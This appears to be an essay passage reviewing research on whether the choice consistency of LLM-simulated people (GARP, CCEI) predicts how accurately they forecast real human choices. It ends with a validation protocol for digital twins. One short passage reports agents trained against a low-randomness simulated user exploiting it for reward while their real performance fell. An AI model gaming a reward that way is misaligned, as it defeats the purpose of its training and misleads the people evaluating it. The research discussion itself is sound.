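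Even a correlation of 0.456 may overstate the link between consistency and predictive accuracy. The consistency test covered all 50 of a person's choices, including the ones the model had to predict, so a careless purchase near the end could lower both the consistency score and the accuracy. Some people may also have followed a rule such as putting a third of the money into each asset, which is perfectly consistent and very easy to predict. And the model was trained on artificial shoppers who never violate GARP, which may have made it especially good at predicting consistent people.

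Inconsistent people can be predictable too, but how predictable anyone is depends on what the forecaster assumes. If somebody always chooses coffee over tea, tea over cocoa, and cocoa over coffee, a forecaster who remembers those three answers will predict them all correctly, but one who assumes that everyone has a ranking will get at least one wrong.

The most direct evidence is in Ellis (2023), *Microeconomic Model Analyses*, a dissertation whose first chapter was written with Shachar Kariv and Erkut Ozbay. Nearly 1,000 people divided budgets among assets that paid out in different circumstances. The researchers predicted each person's choices with a standard economic model and with a variety of machine-learning models, which fit patterns in the data without assuming a utility function. The economic model was more accurate than all of them, and its lead grew as people's choices came closer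 to fitting one preference ordering.

The comparison used two measures, completeness and restrictiveness. Completeness is how much of the possible improvement over a naive guess a model achieves, expressed as a fraction. If the guess misses by 20 on average, the best possible prediction by 10, and the model by 12, the model's completeness is 0.8. Restrictiveness is how badly the model fits artificial data that don't come from people. A model that could fit anything would have high completeness but low restrictiveness, so its good fit to human data would mean little, much as passing GARP means little when budgets hardly cross.

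A later chapter compares two-good budgets with three-good budgets. Adding the third good made the models much more restrictive, especially the economic ones, without greatly reducing their completeness. The economic models, with a single parameter for attitudes to risk, still captured most of what was predictable about individuals.

*What can the demand analyst learn from machine learning?* (Ellis, 2023), a talk on the same experiment, reports that the economic model did well on consistent people regardless of their estimated risk preferences. This counts against the possibility that it did well only because these people were unusually cautious and therefore easy to predict.

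However, the economic model's larger lead doesn't prove that consistent people are easier to predict. Suppose that for a consistent person, the economic model's error is 14 and a machine-learning model's is 18, while for an inconsistent person the errors are 12 and 13. The economic model's lead is larger for the consistent person, even though both models predict the inconsistent person better. The experiment does show that assuming a utility function helps most with people who behave as if they have one. A simulation that makes everybody rational would probably do relatively badly on people who don't behave that way.

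The pattern also appears outside that experiment. Ellis, in *The Value of "Who" and "What" When Predicting Choice Under Risk*, used data representative of the Dutch population and found that expected utility outperformed machine learning on people whose choices were consistent. Ellis also hid various details from the forecasting models and found that demographic details improved predictions, but labels showing which choices came from the same person improved them more.

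Language models that choose consistently are also easy to predict. *When Preferences Fail to Become Incentives* (2026) fitted utility scores to seven recent models' choices between pairs of outcomes in four areas, such as animals and government policy. The choices passed checks for transitivity, and the scores predicted 94.4% of held-out choices. But the models were choosing for themselves, so the 94.4% doesn't measure how well a language model predicts people.

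### Choices that belong to the same person

A person's choices can be related in a looser way than GARP requires. For instance, someone who avoids risky gambles may also be patient about money, and a forecaster who has noticed such patterns can use one kind of choice to predict another. Aguiar (2026), in *Tabular Foundation Models and the Unity of Economic Behaviour*, tested how much these patterns improve prediction.

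The data came from 1,000 American adults who filled in 26 price lists. In a typical price list, each row offers a choice between two options, such as a gamble and a sure amount, and the sure amount changes from row to row. The person's answer is the row at which they switch options. The lists covered eight areas, including risk, delayed payments, losses and sharing money with others.

Aguiar hid all of a person's answers in one area and predicted them from that person's answers in the other seven, using TabFM, a Google model for filling in tables. Aguiar also gave TabFM complete answers from 100 other people so it could infer how the areas were related. In another condition, Aguiar shuffled the visible answers between people. Each answer was still realistic, but a "person" might now have one participant's attitude to risk and another's patience.

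| Prediction method | Average error | Predictions within two rows |
|---|---|---|
| TabFM, person's own answers | 3.54 rows | 50.0% |
| The typical answer for everyone | 4.29 rows | 40.5% |
| TabFM, shuffled answers | 4.55 rows | 32.0% |

With shuffled answers, TabFM did worse than predicting the typical answer for everybody, so its advantage must have come from connections between the answers of each real person. A simulated population could match the real distribution on every question and still lack those connections.

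TabFM did much better when Aguiar hid only one list at a time, because the person's other answers often included a very similar list. It then came within two rows 69.9% of the time, and removing every personal detail except the other choices lowered this only to 69.2%. Given demographic details and reasoning-test scores but none of the person's choices, it came that close 31.6% of the time, compared with 38.6% for the typical answer. This counts against demographic personas, although a model that role-plays might use the same details differently.

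Aguiar then made the forecaster more coherent by replacing TabFM's flexible last stage with a single valuation rule for all 26 lists. The share of predictions within two rows fell from 71.0% to 65.8%. For predictions of the typical answer, the share was 40.4%, so the single rule kept most of TabFM's improvement over that baseline.

The same change also improved predictions of which pairs of attitudes are more strongly correlated across people. The single rule put the correlations in nearly the right order, with a rank correlation of 0.939 with the real data, compared with 0.870 for the flexible version. But its predicted correlations were too strong on average, making the predicted people more coherent than the real ones. Whether that matters depends on whether a researcher wants to predict individuals or find out which attitudes go together.

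None of this tests GARP. Each price list allowed only one switch, so participants couldn't contradict themselves within a list.

### Training a forecaster on rational shoppers

Aguiar and Kashaev predicted the 154 people's choices with a version of Chronos-2 that they had trained further. They generated 50,000 artificial shoppers who satisfied GARP, trained the model on 40,000 of them and used the other 10,000 to check its progress. This training used no real choices.

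To create a shopper, a computer draws prices and splits the budget among the three goods at random. It keeps the basket if it is compatible with the shopper's earlier baskets under GARP, and otherwise draws another. After 50 rounds, the shopper has a complete and consistent history. Because of Afriat's theorem, the researchers didn't have to choose a formula for utility.

The training adjusted only added parameters, which made up about 1% to 2% of the total. The table gives the average distance between predicted and real baskets, so lower is better.

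| Choices predicted | Random baskets | Chronos-2 | Chronos-2 after training | Reduction in error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Next 1 | 31.48 | 20.53 | 14.09 | 31% |
| Next 5 | 29.98 | 16.97 | 14.04 | 17% |
| Next 10 | 29.75 | 16.83 | 13.92 | 17% |
| Next 15 | 29.95 | 17.29 | 14.23 | 18% |

The trained model's error was about 14 however far ahead it predicted. The improvement on the next choice was as large as 31% because the original model did unusually badly on that choice. That figure uses only one choice per person, so the longer horizons are probably a better guide to the size of the improvement.

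Over ten choices, the trained model predicted 121 of the 154 people better than the original did and 33 worse. The average score rose from 0.635 to 0.692, a larger difference than the one between people who satisfied GARP and people who didn't.

This result supports rationality as a working assumption. Only 20 of these people satisfied GARP, but training on perfectly rational shoppers still improved the model's predictions for the group as a whole. A model that predicts unrealistically rational choices must make some mistakes about inconsistent people, but those mistakes may be small compared with the ones it would make without any information about how people respond to prices.

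We can't tell whether rationality was the useful part of the training. Aguiar and Kashaev compared the trained model with the original model and with random baskets, but not with a copy trained on artificial shoppers who violate GARP. Before this training, Chronos-2 had probably been given few, if any, examples of someone dividing a fixed budget, so it could have learned something about that from almost any artificial shoppers.

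The random splits teach the model that people buy less of an asset when its price rises, even without the GARP check. Suppose a shopper with $100 spends a random share on the first asset, averaging one third. The shopper buys 16.7 units on average at a price of $2, and 8.3 at $4. A model trained on these random choices would learn how demand responds to price and that total spending stays fixed.

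One control would repeat the procedure without the GARP check. A second is needed because shoppers who choose at random have no lasting tastes, so the model couldn't learn from them that a person's past choices are informative. The second control could use shoppers who have lasting tastes but make mistakes, with an average CCEI of 0.87 like the real participants. If this training worked at least as well as the original, the benefit would not come from consistency itself.

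Aguiar and Kashaev also suggest checking whether the trained model's own predictions satisfy GARP, but they report no such test. Training on consistent shoppers may have made the predictions more consistent, but until someone measures this, we can't learn from the study how a simulation's consistency relates to its accuracy.

Chronos-2 also differs from a role-playing language model because its input is columns of numbers, not a description of a person to imitate. That input includes 35 of the person's choices in the same task it has to predict, whereas a digital twin usually relies on survey answers about other things.

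### An adviser that learned half of the customer's tastes

In *Learning to Be Homo Economicus*, Kim, Kovach and colleagues (2024) gave a similar task to GPT-4, now an old model. They asked it to divide 100 points between two investments, only one of which would pay out. It acted as a human decision maker in one version and advised a customer in another. In a third, it also received a table of the customer's earlier choices and had to recommend what that customer would like most.

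Kim and colleagues mostly used simulated customers, whose choices they generated from known preferences so they could check whether the recommendations followed those preferences. They used real people's choices only as a robustness check. Each simulated customer had two parameters, ordinary risk aversion and disappointment aversion. Disappointment aversion means giving extra weight to the worse outcome, while elation seeking means giving extra weight to the better one.

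With no information about a customer, GPT-4 was almost perfectly consistent. It was also elation seeking, whereas people are typically disappointment averse. When given a customer's choices, it made safer recommendations to customers who were more risk averse. It also became disappointment averse on average, though less than people typically are. But its recommendations did not significantly track how disappointment averse each customer was.

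All of these recommendations were highly consistent, so a GARP test would not have revealed that GPT-4 had inferred one of the customer's tastes but missed the other.

GPT-4 became slightly less consistent when it saw a customer's choices, which Kim and colleagues note made it more like a human. The resemblance was accidental, because the simulated customers made no mistakes for GPT-4 to copy. GPT-4 became better at matching the customers' attitudes to risk, but its consistency moved further from theirs.

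For customers like these, a perfect adviser and a perfect simulation would give the same answers. With real people, their answers can differ. If a customer sometimes picks a worse investment by mistake, a good adviser should recommend the better one, but a good simulation has to predict the mistake. High consistency is therefore more clearly desirable in an adviser than in a simulation.

### Probability forecasts

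The best evidence that consistency tracks accuracy comes from forecasts of public events. If a language model gives a 60% chance that a candidate will win an election and a 60% chance that the candidate won't, the probabilities sum to 120%, an error that can be detected before the election. Paleka, Sudhir and colleagues (2024), in *Consistency Checks for Language Model Forecasters*, tested whether forecasters that make fewer errors of this kind are also more accurate.

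They built forecasters from eight language models, with and without written reasoning, and asked about events that happened after the models' training data ended. Prediction websites supplied 242 questions, and the researchers generated another 1,000 from news articles. They measured accuracy with the Brier score, the squared difference between the forecast probability and the outcome, which is 1 if the event occurred and 0 if it didn't. Lower scores are better, and always forecasting 50% scores 0.25.

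To measure inconsistency, they imagined a trader betting against each forecaster and calculated the profit the trader could make whatever happened. The money pump index for shoppers works on the same principle. They then compared the forecasters' inconsistency with their Brier scores. In the table, a positive correlation means that more consistent forecasters were more accurate.

| Check | What a consistent forecaster must do | Website questions | News questions |
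|---|---|---|---|
| Conditional | P(A) × P(B if A) = P(A and B) | 0.92 | 0.71 |
| And | Keep P(A and B) within the limits set by P(A) and P(B) | 0.68 | 0.54 |
| Negation | P(A) + P(not A) = 1 | 0.60 | −0.36 |
| Or | Keep P(A or B) within the limits set by P(A) and P(B) | 0.14 | −0.24 |
| All ten checks combined | | 0.62 | 0.49 |

How closely consistency tracks accuracy depends on the check. Negation is the simplest check, and on the news questions, the forecasters that were more consistent on it made worse forecasts. A forecaster can pass it by answering 50% every time, just as a simulated shopper can pass GARP by always splitting the budget in half. Checks on conditional probabilities are harder to pass by accident, which may be why they were more informative.

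Part of the relationship exists because better models are both more consistent and better at predicting. Paleka and colleagues also correlated the Brier scores with the models' errors on MMLU, a general exam, and found correlations of 0.55 for the website questions and 0.38 for the news questions. The combined consistency measure correlated slightly more strongly with the Brier scores than MMLU errors did, and the conditional check correlated much more strongly. However, the study tested few forecasters, and the models are now old. Paleka and colleagues also cite Raj and colleagues, who found little or no relationship on factual questions between accuracy and giving the same answer when the wording changes.

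Probabilities are an easier case than shopping because the correct answers are coherent. Whatever happens, a candidate either wins or doesn't, so every inconsistency must involve some error. Correcting it is even guaranteed to help. Suppose a forecaster gives 0.5 to a win and 0.7 to a loss. These add up to 1.2, so we subtract 0.1 from each:

| | Forecasts 0.5 and 0.7 | Corrected forecasts 0.4 and 0.6 |
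|---|---|---|
| Total squared error if the candidate wins | 0.25 + 0.49 = 0.74 | 0.36 + 0.36 = 0.72 |
| Total squared error if the candidate loses | 0.25 + 0.09 = 0.34 | 0.16 + 0.16 = 0.32 |

The total error falls by 0.02 either way. In general, if the two forecasts add up to 1 + d, subtracting d/2 from each reduces the total error by d²/2. Making a simulated shopper's choices consistent won't necessarily make them more accurate, because the real shopper's choices may be inconsistent.

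Even with this advantage, greater consistency did not reliably produce greater accuracy. Paleka and colleagues built a forecaster that prompts GPT-4o-mini with several related questions and then adjusts the answers to remove contradictions. It became more consistent on the checks they targeted, but it didn't reliably improve on the other checks or in accuracy, as measured by the Brier score.

One reason may be that correcting the two forecasts is guaranteed to reduce their total error but can make one of them worse. If the candidate wins, lowering the forecast of a win from 0.5 to 0.4 raises the error on that question from 0.25 to 0.36. The adjusted forecaster reports only its answer to the original question, so the guarantee doesn't apply to it. The guaranteed reduction is also small unless the contradiction is large.

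Improving accuracy seems to be a better way to get consistency than the reverse. Andrews cites a 2025 study by Chandak and colleagues in which training a model on the outcomes of events it had forecast reduced its inconsistency on Paleka and colleagues' checks, though the training did not target consistency. If the same holds for simulations of people, training a model on people's real choices should make it about as consistent as those people, which could make it less consistent than it is now.

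### The missing experiment

No published study seems to measure both GARP consistency and accuracy against matched people across many language models or personas. Existing work usually measures consistency or accuracy, but not both. For instance, Ford and colleagues found large inconsistencies in six models' estimates of what a described person would pay for flights, apartments and hotels, but they compared the estimates only with one another.

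*Large Language Models are Near-Optimal Decision-Makers with a Non-Human Learning Behavior* (2025) compares models with people on a gambling task. It estimates a "choice consistency" parameter, which is higher when choices follow the estimated values of the options more closely. OpenAI's o4-mini and a DeepSeek model were highly deterministic. Claude, Gemini and another GPT model varied more, as people did, but their attitudes to risk differed from people's. Claude was strongly risk seeking, and the other two were more cautious than people. Five models are too few to be sure, but the results suggest that a simulation can vary its choices as people do without matching their attitude to risk.

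*Mind the (DH) Gap!* (2026) comes closer to addressing this question. It defines measures of how well one chooser's behavior predicts another's, where the choosers can be people or models. It also defines three measures of consistency, which cover changes in the order of the options, in the explanation the prompt asks for, and in whether the outcomes are gains or losses.

The last of these shows how much depends on the definition. A model gets the top score if it picks an option among gains exactly as often as it rejects the mirror-image option among losses. Suppose a cautious person takes a sure $30 over a 50% chance of $60, then accepts a sure loss of $30 over a 50% chance of losing $60. These choices are compatible with expected utility, but they would score zero. This measure's relationship with accuracy, if it has one, could be quite different from GARP's.

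The missing experiment would need people who have made many budget choices, and simulations that see some of those choices and predict the rest. The 154-person panel could already supply the human choices. A researcher could give language models each person's first 35 choices, ask them to predict the last 15, and measure accuracy as Aguiar and Kashaev did.

Consistency and predictive accuracy should be measured on separate sets of budgets. If the same answers supply both measures, a gap between the person's consistency and the simulation's can guarantee some wrong predictions, so part of the relationship between consistency and accuracy would be true by definition. Separate budgets are easy to add, because a simulation can answer hundreds of extra questions that no person has seen.

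The number of simulations matters more than the number of people. With 12 simulations, a correlation has to reach about 0.58 to be statistically significant at the usual 5% level. With 50, about 0.28 is enough. The simulations would also have to cover a wide range of consistency scores, which may be difficult with current models if nearly all of them score close to 1. Smaller models, higher temperatures and awkwardly worded prompts could produce lower scores.

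These differences would create a new problem, because small models are likely to be worse at everything. Here are invented results for two models, each with two prompts:

| Simulation | CCEI | Average prediction error |
|---|---|---|
| Large model, prompt A | 0.99 | 15 |
| Large model, prompt B | 0.93 | 13 |
| Small model, prompt A | 0.85 | 25 |
| Small model, prompt B | 0.80 | 24 |

Across all four simulations, higher consistency goes with lower error (the correlation between the CCEI and the error is −0.86). But within each model, the less consistent prompt predicts people better. The overall correlation would mislead a researcher choosing a prompt, so the experiment has to compare prompts within the same model as well as compare models.

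A linear correlation could also miss the most important pattern. If people have an average CCEI of 0.87, predictions might improve as the simulations' scores rise towards 0.87, then get worse as the scores approach 1. The analysis should therefore test whether a simulation's distance from the human score predicts its errors better than the score itself does.

Finally, the researcher could change consistency directly, as Paleka and colleagues did with forecasts. The researcher would adjust the 15 baskets that a simulation predicts for a person just enough to satisfy GARP, then compare the errors before and after. Both sets of predictions come from the same model and the same information, so differences in general ability can't explain the result. The correction might well reduce errors for the 20 people who satisfy GARP and increase them for some of the other 134.

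## How should consistency tests be used when a simulation is validated?

Until someone runs that experiment, researchers who simulate people have to decide how much weight to give a consistency score. The published advice conflicts, partly because it addresses two different goals, making AI systems rational and learning about people.

Andrews wants to use axiom tests both to evaluate language models and to train them. Neither use requires correct answers or human ratings. A developer could add 1 − CCEI to the training loss. A model with a CCEI of 0.8 would incur a penalty of 0.2, and a model that satisfied GARP would incur none. Andrews is wary of using the money pump index this way because it can jump when a choice changes slightly, while the CCEI changes smoothly.

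He also suggests having a second model propose new budgets, guided by the first model's earlier violations. Developers would word each problem in several ways and count contradictory answers as violations. But a model could satisfy every axiom and still have terrible beliefs and goals, so he proposes these penalties as an addition to other kinds of training and evaluation.

Larooij and Törnberg are more skeptical about internal checks. They reviewed 35 papers that simulate societies of interacting people and found that 15 relied entirely on subjective validation, such as judging whether the behavior looked believable. An objective test would improve on that, but they doubt that internal consistency checks, such as changing a prompt to see whether a simulated social network responds as expected, do more than verify that the program basically works. They argue that a simulated person should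 act like the person it represents, not just consistently with itself.

Mooney and colleagues make almost the opposite complaint, that researchers settle for answers that look human and neglect coherence. They argue that human participants are useful to social science because what people say in a survey helps predict what they do later. The two complaints are compatible if simulated people only have to be as coherent as real ones.

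### Why a close resemblance can still mislead

Hullman and colleagues argue that a simulation's partial resemblance to people, including agreement with economic theory, never justifies replacing human participants in confirmatory research, which is meant to settle whether a hypothesis is true. They object less to using simulations to choose which experiments to run on people.

Their main reason is that a simulation's errors may be related to what the researcher is studying. Suppose that half of 100 nurses and half of 100 bus drivers buy coffee. A simulation predicts every driver correctly but wrongly predicts that 20 of the nurses buy it. It is right about 180 of the 200 people, or 90%, but it predicts that 70% of nurses and 50% of drivers buy coffee, a difference that doesn't exist. This could happen even if every simulated nurse satisfied GARP.

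Hullman and colleagues cite a case in which substituting predictions that were 90% accurate biased an estimate by about 30%, and the 95% confidence intervals contained the true value only about 40% of the time. To rule out such problems, a researcher would have to show that the errors don't affect the quantity of interest, which normally requires the human data that the simulation was supposed to replace.

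### Correcting a simulation with a small human sample

They favor statistical calibration, which uses some human answers to correct many simulated ones. Suppose a company wants to know how much its customers would spend on coffee each week at a new price.

1. It simulates 10,000 customers, who spend $6.80 on average.
2. It asks 100 real customers, chosen at random, and they spend $5.50 on average.
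3. It simulates the same 100 customers, who spend $6.50 on average. In this matched sample, the simulation is therefore $1.00 too high.
4. It subtracts this gap from the large simulated average, which gives $5.80.

In symbols:

> corrected average = large simulated average + (human average − simulated average in the matched sample)

The simulation predicts lower spending for these 100 people than for customers in general, which suggests that the sample happened to include too many light coffee drinkers. The correction therefore adds 30 cents to the human average of $5.50.

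How much of the 30 cents to add depends on how well the simulation distinguishes light coffee drinkers from heavy ones. A method called prediction-powered inference, in its newer form, multiplies the adjustment by a weight λ, which it estimates from the data:

> corrected average = 5.50 + λ × (6.80 − 6.50)

With λ = 1 the answer is $5.80, as before. If the simulated answers contain no information about individuals, the best λ is 0, and the estimate is just the human average. If the simulated answers vary as much as the real ones but have a correlation of only 0.2 with them, setting the weight λ to 1 makes the variance of the estimate about 60% larger than it would be with the 100 people alone.

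With the best weight and a very large simulated sample, n people give an estimate as precise as n/(1 − r²) people would without the simulation, where r is the correlation between the real and simulated answers.

| Correlation between real and simulated answers | What 100 people are worth with the simulation |
|---|---|
| 0.20 | 104 people |
| 0.35 | 114 people |
| 0.50 | 133 people |
| 0.70 | 196 people |
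| 0.90 | 526 people |

In the 19 studies by Peng and colleagues, the twins correlated with their humans at about 0.2 on average, so adding them to a human sample would help about as much as recruiting four more people per hundred. Published gains are only a little larger. Hullman and colleagues describe a study in which adding 100,000 simulated decisions about moral dilemmas to 10,000 human ones raised the effective sample to at most 11,275. In two social surveys with 100 human responses, the gain was at most 14%.

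This calculation doesn't use the CCEI. If every simulated customer splits the budget equally, they are all perfectly consistent, but their identical answers contain no information about which customers spend more, so they save nothing.

Calibration assumes that the human sample comes from the population being simulated, or that the researcher can reweight it to match. It also assumes that the model wasn't trained on the answers in the sample. Even then, calibration removes bias only on average across samples, so the gap measured in one small sample can be misleading. *When Can You Trust Your Synthetic Users?* (2026) finds no universal minimum sample size, because the size needed depends on how much answers vary, who responds and which subgroup the researcher is studying.

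Overall accuracy is also an unreliable guide to how many people are needed, according to *Rectification Difficulty and Optimal Sample Allocation in LLM-Augmented Surveys* (2026). A simulation might capture differences between respondents on whether they would pay $4 more for an oat-milk latte, but give nearly everyone the same answer on banning gas stoves. The researcher should then ask more people the stove question. Hullman and colleagues point out that once a researcher has enough human answers to estimate the gap well, those answers may be sufficient without the simulation.

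All of this requires people to have answered the question of interest. *SYN-DIGITS* (Fan, Huang and colleagues, 2026) proposes a method for questions that nobody has answered. The researchers tested it on film ratings by 500 people. They created a simulated "twin" of each person by giving GPT-4.1-mini that person's ratings of some films and having it rate 250 others as that person. To predict people's ratings of one of the 250 films, they used the twins' ratings to fit a regression that predicted the film's rating from ratings of the other 249. They then applied the regression to people's real ratings of those 249 films.

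The twins' direct predictions correlated with the real ratings at 0.349 on average. Putting each person's real ratings of the other new films into the prompt raised the average correlation to 0.406, and the best regression raised it to 0.516. Inaccurate twins can therefore be useful if the relationships between their answers resemble those between people's answers. An axiom test also examines relationships between a simulation's answers, but it compares them with a theory of rational choice instead of with people's answers.

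### Training a simulation to satisfy the axioms

Training a simulation with Andrews's penalty will probably raise its CCEI, because the training rewards higher scores. A later score near 1 would show that the training had worked, but it would not be independent evidence about the simulation. Testing an axiom that the developer left out of the training would be more informative, though it would still test only rationality.

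The training could also remove mistakes that the simulation ought to reproduce, for example if differences between wordings are counted as violations. In a well-known experiment by Tversky and Kahneman, people tended to prefer a sure option when the outcomes were described as gains and a risky one when the same outcomes were described as losses. Later studies have also found this effect, often in a weaker form. A simulation that had learned to ignore wording would not show it, and would be useless for trying out different wordings of a questionnaire.

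Training for other goals already seems to make some models less humanlike. *OdysSim* (2026) compared simulated customers with real people doing the same retail and airline tasks. Some of the models most heavily trained as helpful assistants, including Gemini 3.1 Pro and Claude Opus 4, were among the worst at behaving like customers. This suggests that a quality developers want in an assistant can be a fault in a simulated person, though it isn't evidence about axiom training.

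On the other hand, training on perfectly rational artificial shoppers made Aguiar and Kashaev's forecasting model better at predicting real choices, most of them by people who violated GARP. A developer could look for the right balance by minimizing

> error in predicting people's choices + w × (1 − CCEI)

and trying several values of w. The value to keep is the one that best predicts human choices left out of the training. If that value is zero, the penalty isn't helping.

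Training the simulation to match the average human CCEI would not solve the problem, because a model could lower its score to 0.87 by making random mistakes, without making any of the mistakes people make.

### Using a simulation to choose a price

A simulation that is accurate on average can still give bad advice about which price to charge. *LLM-Powered Virtual Population for Demand Simulation and Pricing* uses GPT-5-mini to estimate how likely each of 50 kinds of customer is to buy a pair of trousers at each price. It weights these estimates to fit past H&M sales, then picks the price with the best simulated result, such as the highest expected revenue. Here is what could go wrong, with invented weekly profits for a coffee shop:

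| Price | Real profit | Simulated profit | Error |
|---|---|---|---|
| $5 | $900 | $880 | −$20 |
| $6 | **$1,000** | $1,040 | +$40 |
| $7 | $950 | $930 | −$20 |
| $8 | $800 | **$1,100** | +$300 |
| $9 | $600 | $300 | −$300 |

The errors average zero, but the shop picks $8, where the simulation's estimate is much too high. The shop expects $1,100 and earns $800, when it could have earned $1,000. Picking the highest score favors options with large positive errors as well as good options. *WingBench* (2026), a paper on aircraft wing design, calls this the optimizer's curse, after a 2006 paper by Smith and Winkler.

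More options make the problem worse. Suppose all the options are equally good and the simulation's errors follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of $100. The winner will look about $154 better than it is if there are 10 options, and $251 better if there are 100. In *WingBench*, errors also vary most for designs unlike those in the existing data, and the search for better designs leads towards such designs. A seller considering prices it has never charged has the same problem.

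Axiom tests can detect only errors that make choices inconsistent with each other. Suppose that simulated shoppers always spend half of a $10 budget on coffee, which the shop buys for $3 a pound. The shop receives $5 from each shopper at any price, but a higher price means it has to supply less coffee. Its profit per shopper is $2.50 at $6 a pound, $4.50 at $30 and $4.95 at $300. A search for the most profitable price will therefore choose the highest one available. Real customers would go elsewhere long before the price got that high, but the simulated shoppers still have a perfect CCEI.

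Simulations of real sales conversations show a similar bias. Chen (2026), in *Simulated Customers Never Walk Away*, used 2,790 conversations between an AI sales agent and customers of a Chinese matchmaking service, 793 of which led to a payment. Language models read the beginning of a conversation and wrote the customer's next message. Another model then rated the real and simulated messages on a scale from 0, for resisting the sale, to 4, for deciding to buy. On average, the simulated messages scored 0.09 higher than the real ones for people who eventually paid and 0.40 higher for people who didn't.

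The simulated customers kept considering the offer when real people had lost interest, though they didn't make false purchases. After a sales pitch, 75% of simulated replies showed the customer still deliberating, compared with 45% of real replies. A company that tuned its agent on these simulated customers would overestimate the value of pitching. Telling the model that the customer could lose interest reduced the average error, but mostly by making the eventual buyers too reluctant. An axiom test would probably not reveal any of this, because asking a few more questions before deciding isn't inconsistent.

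Training an AI agent against a simulation is another form of optimization. In *LOGIGEN* (2026), agents trained to help a simulated user running at a temperature of 0.1 quickly earned high rewards, but their performance with a different simulated user rose and then fell as training continued. Reducing randomness makes a simulated person look more consistent, but here it also made the simulation easier to exploit. *LOGIGEN* recommends more varied simulated users.

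Simulated users tend to make the agents they are used to test look good. *Mind the Sim2Real Gap in User Simulation for Agentic Tasks* (2026) found that GPT-4o was polite in 49.0% of its messages when playing a customer, compared with 15.3% for real people. Some models also volunteered details, such as an order number, that a real customer might leave out.

### A protocol

Suppose a company has built digital twins of its customers to predict grocery purchases at new prices. It could test them in six steps.

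1. Fix the unit and the purpose. The company decides whether a batch of answers represents one customer or many, and keeps the role fixed within each batch if it represents one. It also decides whether it needs to predict individuals, the spread of purchases or the effect of a price change, and how large an error it can tolerate. This step can't reject a simulation. It can reject an unsuitable test, such as applying GARP to the average basket of many customers.

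2. Check the power of the test. Before using a set of budgets, the company simulates shoppers who choose at random and shoppers who switch between two sets of tastes. If many of them pass, it should reject the budgets and design better ones. No budgets can catch a shopper who always splits the money equally. A second model can search for budgets that expose violations, as Andrews suggests, but the company should use fresh budgets for the comparison with people. Otherwise it will have selected problems on which the twins do unusually badly.

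3. Compare the whole distribution of scores with a human sample. People and twins need the same budgets and the same number of choices, because adding choices can lower a CCEI but never raise it. The average isn't enough. If half of the customers score 1 and half score 0.74, a simulation in which everybody scores 0.87 has the right average but resembles no one. With independent samples of 100 people and 100 simulated people, a standard test detects a difference if the shares scoring below some value differ by about 19 percentage points. This step can reject the claim that the twins are as consistent as people, whether they score too high or too low. It can't show that they have the right tastes.

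4. Vary the wording. Changes to the persona and changes to the question need different standards. Ye, Cao and colleagues (2026), in *Stop Drawing Scientific Claims from LLM Social Simulations Without Robustness Audits*, had GPT-5.2 play a game in which each player chooses whether to cooperate. Changing only the format of the persona, while keeping its meaning the same, shifted the cooperation rate by up to 76 percentage points. The same change shifted another model's rate by just one point. No human participant ever sees a persona prompt, so there is no human effect for such a shift to reproduce. Whatever the true cooperation rate is, at least one of two results that are 76 points apart must be wrong by at least 38 points. This is a rare case in which an internal check can prove a large error without any human data. When the wording of the question changes, people's answers may change too,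 so the company should give both versions to people and reject the simulation if its shift is clearly different from theirs. Ye and colleagues recommend stricter checks for stronger claims, with the strictest for simulations that guide policy.

5. Run the joint test. The company pools each customer's real choices with the twin's predictions, using budgets that change along with the prices. For a customer whose preferences are consistent and haven't changed, a failure rejects at least one of the predictions.

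6. Test the twins on human choices that played no part in building or adjusting them. The comparison should use the target from the first step, and the twins should beat simple alternatives, such as predicting the typical basket for everyone. This step can reject the simulation for its intended purpose, even if it passed all the others. Published experiments are a useful start but don't replace the company's own data. Liu, Shang and colleagues (2026), in *Validated Behavioral Hypotheses as a Lens for Evaluating Participant Simulation*, compared ten models, each with four kinds of persona, with the results of 12 human studies. On a measure of agreement about the size of effects, where 1 is perfect and 0 is what unrelated effects would score, the best combination reached 0.292.

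If the company has used the simulation to choose a price, it needs new human data at that price, since the price may have looked best only because of the simulation's error. In the coffee example, the shop could try both $6 and $8 for a few weeks each before changing its price permanently. Real profits of about $1,000 at $6 and $800 at $8 would show that the simulation's recommendation was wrong, however consistent the simulated customers were.
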